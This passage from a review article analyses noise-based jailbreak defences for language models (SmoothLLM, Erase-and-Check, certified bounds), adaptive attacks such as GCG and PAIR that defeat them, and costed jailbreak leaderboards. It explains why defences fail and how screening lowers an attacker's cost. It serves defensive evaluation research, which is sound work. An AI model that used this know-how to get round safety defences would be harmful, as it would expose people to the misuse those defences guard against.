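The defence relies on the strings GCG finds being brittle. Without a defence, they succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters in a string could reduce success to below 1%. The full defence kept GCG's success below 1% on both models when it used more than six copies and replaced characters at random.

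In the earlier tests, researchers added noise to requests that a model refused, and failures suggested that the refusals were weak. SmoothLLM instead adds noise to an attack that already works, and the attack stops working. Here, sensitivity to noise shows that the attack string is brittle, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker can break the undefended model. GCG succeeded almost twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama 2, yet its strings stopped working under noise on both.

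The paper's guarantee assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it works if fewer than k of its characters change and fails otherwise. The probability α that one noisy copy defeats the attack is then the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the string. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

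where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. If k is 5 and the noise replaces 5% of the characters in the prompt, α is about 0.50, and ten copies stop the attack 62% of the time. If the noise replaces 10%, α rises to about 0.99 and the vote almost never fails.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues measure p on the input image itself, and their guarantee covers every attack within the radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on α, a property of the attack prompt that the defender must assume or measure on known attacks, so it doesn't cover a less brittle string that an attacker might find.

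A vote also helps only if most copies defeat the attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each of N copies defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε when α is at least ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)). For 95% success with 20 copies, an α of 0.77 is enough. If α is below one half, adding many more copies makes the defence more likely to fail.

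Stronger noise usually raises α but makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Lin and colleagues try to reduce this loss of accuracy by repairing each noisy copy before the model answers it, for example with a spell-check or a paraphrase.

### A certificate that allows for exceptions

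Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working once k characters change. They used GCG and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that success declined gradually and levelled off above zero. The curve

ASR(k) = ae⁻ᵇᵏ + c

fitted the results well, where k is the number of changed characters, b sets the speed of the decline and c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. An exponential makes sense if a few characters are critical to the attack and each random change has the same chance of hitting one.

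They therefore replace the original assumption with a weaker one, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε if at least k characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the fitted curve for attack success was 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at six characters. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the noise changes 24. At least six of those changes fall in the attack string about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, although three are enough by their formula.

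That calculation assumes every attack prompt has the same small chance of surviving, but the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. If the remaining 5% comes from one prompt in 20 surviving almost any change, voting cannot stop those prompts, however many copies the defence uses. A defender would need to measure how survival varies between prompts before relying on the vote.

Under noise, the success rate of PAIR's prompts generally fell more slowly than that of GCG's and remained higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to GCG's dependence on an exact sequence of characters, whereas PAIR relies on the meaning of ordinary sentences, which remain understandable after a few typos. The fitted values also differ between models and kinds of noise, so a defender must estimate them again for each combination. Both models were small, and the certificate assumes an attacker who does not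 adapt to the defence.

### Attacks written in ordinary language

SmoothLLM's own tests show a similar difference between attacks. The defence nearly eliminated GCG's success, but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. (On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29.)

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined this weakness on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts use devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and don't depend on a short string to work. The number of characters that must change to make the attack fail can therefore exceed the number the noise changes, in which case the certificate provides no guarantee.

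In one of their case studies, adding character noise made the attack more successful. This fits the finding by Vega and colleagues that typos weaken refusals. Noise can break a brittle attack string, but it can also make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise. If the prompt contains no such string, noise can only help the attacker.

Erase-and-Check's guarantee doesn't rely on noise, but it has the same limitation. The method deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has appended d or fewer tokens, one of those versions is the original harmful request, so the filter is at least as likely to catch the attack as the plain request. Pratap and colleagues found that the success rate of ordinary-language jailbreaks stayed exactly the same no matter how many tokens the defence deleted.

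### What an attacker who knows the defence can do

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack and a mathematical lower bound to estimate worst-case robustness from both sides. Their attack is a version of GCG that searches against the whole system, including its defences. They tested it with 50 harmful requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which probably overstates how much harmful help the attack obtained.

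Four deterministic defences, including a filter for improbable text and a prompt that reminds the model to behave safely, failed when the attacker searched against the defended system. On Llama 3 8B, they refused 98% to 100% of attacks prepared against the undefended model, but they refused none of the attacks prepared against the defended one. Across three models, none of the four refused more than 2% of the attacks prepared against the defended system.

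Three randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of the attacks, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Random changes make it hard to measure whether the search for an attack is improving, much as gradient masking does. They argue that 20 added tokens should be enough to change how a safety detector classifies a request, so the search probably missed many successful attacks. For the same reason, SmoothLLM's finding that an adaptive version of GCG did no better than the ordinary one is weak evidence of robustness. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the stronger attack got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of requests.

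### A lower bound from a packing problem

Chen and colleagues smooth a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe, to get a bound that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The detector labels many noisy copies of a prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if the share labeled harmful reaches a threshold τ. The bound depends on how far an attacker can lower that share by changing d tokens.

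They treat this as a knapsack problem, in which each possible noisy text is an item with a weight and a value. The weight is the probability that noise produces the text from the original prompt, and the value is the probability that noise produces it from the attacked prompt. The worst possible detector flags texts whose total weight is p, the share measured on the original prompt, and whose total value is as small as possible. To find it, the method adds texts in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, until the total weight reaches p. With Gaussian noise on pictures, this selects a half-space and gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues.

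The result for text is much weaker. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β. A noisy copy could have come from either the original or the attacked prompt only if the noise hides all d tokens that differ, which has probability βᵈ. If the detector flags a share p of the original prompt's copies, it is therefore certain to flag only a share p − (1 − βᵈ) of the attacked prompt's copies. If p is 0.9995 and β is 0.1, that guaranteed share is 9.95% after one changed token, 0.95% after two and 0.05% after three. A system that blocks a prompt when half of its copies are flagged would have no guarantee against even one changed token.

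Hiding more tokens increases βᵈ but makes the request harder to recognise, which lowers p. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a method that keeps a random subset of tokens. The method is more likely to leave out the attacker's changes when it keeps only a few tokens, and it gives no guarantee if it keeps every token.

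Chen and colleagues get useful bounds by setting τ at 0.000046, so the system blocks a prompt if the detector flags about one in 22,000 noisy copies. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts but did not check the false alarm rate on a separate set. With τ at 0.1 or 0.5, the average certified change was zero tokens in all the configurations they compared. Such a low threshold would require tens of thousands of detector runs to decide on a single prompt. Certification used a million noisy copies per request, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end processors.

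### Certified changes and real jailbreaks

The table shows the average number of changes that the smoothed detectors are certain to withstand. In the first four rows, the attacker may replace tokens or characters anywhere in the request. In the last row, the attacker cannot change the first ten tokens but may make replacements in the rest of the request and in padding added after it.

| Detector | Hidden tokens | Random tokens | Random characters |
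|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 token | 1.02 tokens | 2.25 characters |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 tokens | 1.86 tokens | 3.24 characters |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 tokens | 1.54 tokens | 3.16 characters |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 tokens | 2.02 tokens | 3.84 characters |
| Llama 3 8B, protected opening | 6.57 tokens | 6.41 tokens | 5.26 characters |

The attack strings in the same study were 20 tokens long, about ten times the largest certified change for a whole request and three times the largest when the opening was protected. The average GCG string in SmoothLLM's Llama 2 tests had 95 characters, compared with a certified change of at most about five characters.

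Better mathematics could not raise the figures for whole requests much if the detector judges meaning correctly. Changing two or three important words can make a harmful request harmless, and the detector should then stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens carried each request's harmful meaning, and estimated that such a detector could withstand an average of only 2.12 arbitrary token changes. But a jailbreak can change far more tokens and keep the harmful meaning, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how far an attack has moved from the original request.

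The certificates also don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, so they don't apply to a request that an attacker wraps in a story or rewrites at a different length. Random token noise lowered refusal rates against one attack that relies on examples placed in the prompt. Vicuna's rate fell from 66% without a defence to 16% with the noise, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 86% to 73%.

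## What can a safety evaluation use cheap sensitivity measures for?

An evaluator might use a noise test or another low-compute score to clear a model as safe, rank models, decide where to focus attacks, or check whether a claimed defence works. An error in the score does far more harm in some of these uses than in others.

### Clearing a model as safe

Suppose a test that takes little compute catches 80% of vulnerable models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. An evaluator applies it to two groups of 100 models, one with 20 vulnerable models and the other with 95.

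| | 20 of 100 vulnerable | 95 of 100 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable models that pass | 4 | 19 |
| Sound models that pass | 64 | 4 |
| Vulnerable share of the models that pass | 6% | 83% |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but a pass is weaker evidence that a model is sound in the second group because so few models there are sound. To bring the vulnerable share of passing models in that group down to 6%, the test would have to catch 99.7% of vulnerable models without flagging any more sound ones. Nobody has shown that a noise test is that accurate.

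Which group is more realistic depends on what counts as vulnerable. If a model is vulnerable whenever any attacker can get one harmful answer from it, nearly every model qualifies. PAIR succeeded on almost every request in tests by Vega and colleagues, and adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. A pass-or-fail test by this standard is of little use, because the evaluator already knows the answer. Models still differ in how much effort it takes to break them, so it is better to measure that effort.

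### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published such a measure in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

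Researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The random draws count as random perturbations, but unlike typos, they can rewrite the whole request.

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who works through the combinations in random order:

1. Try a combination on 8 requests, and discard it unless it works on at least 4.
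2. Test each survivor on 95 more requests, and stop at the first that works on at least 75% of all 103.

The estimated cost is the price of one attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations the attacker expects to try. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, the first step takes 8 attempts, and the second takes 95 more. If 5% of combinations survive the first step, the average combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. If 1 in 100 passes both steps, the attacker expects to try 100 combinations, at a cost of 0.02 × 12.75 × 100, or about $25. A final factor raises the estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

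| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in each domain |

The $14,200 is a lower limit, based on the same reasoning as the upper limit on the failure rate when a noise test finds no failures. It is the same for every model and domain where no universal jailbreak was found, so it can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, although both are cheap to break in the other four domains.

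The limit holds only for an attacker who draws from this collection at random. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the model, such as GCG, which they note can be especially effective on the most robust targets. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. Across 7,826 harmful requests, the two models' remaining weakness was mostly to adaptive attacks, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost completely failed. For the strongest models, random draws may therefore mostly test attacks that developers have already learned to stop.

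### Ranking models

Beyer and colleagues found that compliance with plain harmful requests ranked 33 open models well, but it would hardly separate the commercial models that Timm and colleagues tested. Timm and colleagues report that every model refused almost every plain request about chemical and explosive threats, yet a universal jailbreak for chemical threats cost an estimated $102 on Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 on Fable 5. The random combinations did separate the models, but they required more attempts than a typical noise test. The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model, including those with the expert combinations.

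Helm and colleagues describe an alternative that requires much less testing. It predicts how often attacks succeed against a new model by combining the success rate on a few attack prompts with the known rates for similar models. They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers. A separate program converts each answer into a vector, and two models count as similar if their answers to the same prompts have similar vectors.

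With 50 prompts, a saving of about 98%, the method gets a detection score of 0.94. This score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the most vulnerable quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags.

Comparing a model with other models lowered the average error by about 5 percentage points over just scoring its answers when there were 5 prompts, but by only 0.3 points when there were 50. Harmless prompts were about as useful for this comparison as a typical category of harmful ones, so the way a model answers in general gives some information about how easily it can be jailbroken.

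The method also worked on 100 versions of the small model Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts. Success rates across these versions ranged from 22% to 80%, and the method reached a detection score of 0.86 using 50 prompts. An evaluator could therefore use it to find weak configurations as well as weak models.

However, it predicts the success of a fixed set of single-turn attack prompts. No attacker responded to a refusal, and the main judge counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. A noise score would be useful if it predicted the success of adaptive attacks better than this method does with the same number of answers. Nobody has yet made that comparison.

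### Choosing where to spend attack effort

A low-compute sensitivity score can be less accurate here because the evaluator will attack the model anyway and only needs the score to target those attacks better than chance.

Timm and colleagues used this kind of screening to reduce the number of attempts in their own tests. Running all 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. They first ran the combinations on 40 requests, 8 per domain, which took 240,000 attempts, and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than 4 of a domain's 8 requests. If requests succeed independently, this rule keeps 97% of combinations with a true success rate of 75% and discards 89% of those with a rate of 25%. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per domain, and those that passed on the full set of 72.

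Screening also helps attackers. Without it, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak was roughly 5 to 11 times higher, depending on the model and domain. Screens of one to five requests saved the most. Larger screens saved less because the extra requests added to the cost.

The random combinations also tended to succeed more often where the expert's did. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the two success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. This covers only two models, and some agreement was likely because both sets drew on the same techniques. The expert's combinations were also far more successful. On Grok, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, 46% were, compared with 2%. An evaluator could have used the random results to decide where the expert should start, but not to estimate how often the expert would succeed.

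The main danger of screening with a sensitivity measure is that it misses a weakness, which nobody then attacks. Evaluators could estimate how often this happens by spending part of their budget attacking a random sample of the prompts or techniques that the screen rejected.

### Checking a claimed defence

Noise tests could have raised early doubts about image defences that only masked their gradients. They are much less useful for confirming that a defence works, because training an image classifier on noise improves its score on these tests without making it resist attacks. The evaluator needs results for the same model with and without the defence, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

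Pratap and colleagues' results show why an evaluation should also test models without the defence. Four of their six models refused all 100 single-turn jailbreaks with no defence. Anyone who tested a defence only on those models would have credited it with refusals that the models already made.

Before looking at the results, they also recorded what they expected to see if each defence's assumptions failed. For SmoothLLM, they expected attacks in ordinary language to succeed at least as often as without the defence, however many noisy copies it used. The average success rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it. On Phi-4, the rate was 38% with SmoothLLM and 24% without it.

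Across the five defences tested on single-turn attacks, the attack success rate rose in 11 of 30 model-defence pairings. That count overstates the harm the defences did, because seven of the 11 involve models whose rate started at zero and could not fall. On the two models that were initially vulnerable, the rate rose in four of ten pairings and fell in six.

Testing on harmless prompts reveals defences that work by refusing more prompts of every kind. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that places an example of a refused attack before each prompt. The share of harmless prompts that models answered fell from 73% to 41%, about as large a drop as the one in harmful answers. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts, with or without noise, would have thought the defence a clear improvement.

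### Attack success is a noisy target

If measured attack success rates were unreliable, even a perfect proxy for vulnerability would predict them imperfectly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

They show that a well-known comparison fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, but the sampling attack could use the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got only one. In their own test on Llama 2 7B, drawing 50 answers to each plain request at a high temperature succeeded on 83% of requests. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 designed jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model.

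The number of tries allowed can reverse which of two attacks ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack was 32 percentage points ahead when it could use up to 25 answers and DeepInception could use only one. It was 50 points behind when each could use at most five. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

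Judges fail the second condition in different ways for different attacks. In the same study, translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search and 2.7% according to a language model judge. Many answers contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English.

Errors can also differ between models. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

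tα + f(1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If t is 76% and f is 16% for one model, it measures 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the other, it measures 60%. A proxy that correctly rated the two models as equal would then seem to be wrong.

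This problem has occurred in an industry benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured harmful-answer rate of 37.9%. Yet the average measured rate under attack was only 18.7%, so the judge's error rates in the main test must have differed from those in the check.

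Random variation in the judge's verdicts adds further noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked a judge model for up to ten verdicts on each jailbreak. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered measured success by 12 to 24 percentage points. They conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but the stricter rule also changes what counts as a success. A jailbreak that the judge flags as harmful 90% of the time would be flagged all ten times only 35% of the time.

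The judge's temperature mattered even more. Under the ten-verdict rule, the measured success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. The ranking of the other three attacks (PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N) stayed the same when the number of verdicts changed. Rankings of attacks may therefore be more stable than success rates, although some of these tests used only ten requests.

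Random measurement error in the proxy and the target weakens the correlation between them. The measured correlation is roughly the true correlation times √(ab), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how strongly each correlates with a repeat of itself. If a noise test has a reliability of 0.8 and attack success has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect proxy would have a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Reporting both reliabilities would help readers judge whether a low correlation comes from a poor proxy or a noisy measurement of the target.

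### A fair test of a noise score

A study would need about 30 models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 roughly four times in five. It would need more if many of them came from the same family, since related models provide less independent evidence. Several of the comparisons between noise and attacks use only six to eight models.

The researchers should choose the kind of noise, its strength and the judge using one set of models, then keep them fixed for a second set, rather than tuning the noise to each model as Dubey and colleagues did for their attack. The attacks on the second set should be adaptive and should not be used to develop the score.

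The study should test more than one attack, and more than one configuration of each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also reporting union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If two variants each break 40% of requests, with no overlap, union coverage is 80%. The study should also report results for each attack separately, since a sensitivity score may predict vulnerability to one attack but not to another.

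A safety evaluation also has to separate noise sensitivity from plain refusal strength. Maple and colleagues used a data collection design that would be useful here, sending each of 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both as written and inside jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe answers was 11.1% for the requests as written and 18.7% for the jailbreaks. They call the difference the Resilience Gap.

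It would be misleading to judge a proxy by how well it predicts the gap between the rates of unsafe answers under attack and to plain requests. Across the benchmark's 11 categories of harm, the plain rate has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the rate under attack but about −0.9 with the gap (calculated from the published figures), partly because the gap is calculated by subtracting the plain rate. A noise score that partly reflects weak refusals could therefore seem to predict resistance to attack. A partial correlation that controls for refusals of plain requests avoids this problem.

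Finally, the score must still predict attack success after developers train models to improve it. Researchers could test this by training copies of several models to fail less often under noise, then repeating the attacks. If the noise scores improve and attack success stays the same, the score will stop being useful as soon as developers optimise for it. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts and the details of its judge secret to make such tuning harder. Secrecy would protect a noise test less well, because a developer can generate similar noise without knowing the exact samples.

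### What leading laboratories report

Most of the evidence on noise and jailbreaks comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Leading commercial systems are much larger and combine the model with classifiers that monitor conversations for misuse. A noise test of the model alone could miss the classifiers' effect, and a test of the whole system might mostly measure the classifiers.

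OpenAI and Anthropic support their 2026 robustness claims with attack tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also repeats jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work, and runs new rounds of automated attacks.

The 59% figure comes from a test that used different attacks and a different definition of failure from the leaderboard, which shows no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber or any other domain, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI presents its figure as a result of better model training, so it may describe the model's own refusals, whereas Timm and colleagues attacked the system through its public interface. A proxy that predicts one of these results well could therefore predict the other badly.

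In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also says it chose a wide safety margin for cyber misuse, so its classifiers block some harmless requests. A low error rate under random noise on such a system could partly reflect this caution.

Developers and attackers don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Validating a proxy on such systems requires first deciding which disputed cases count as failures.
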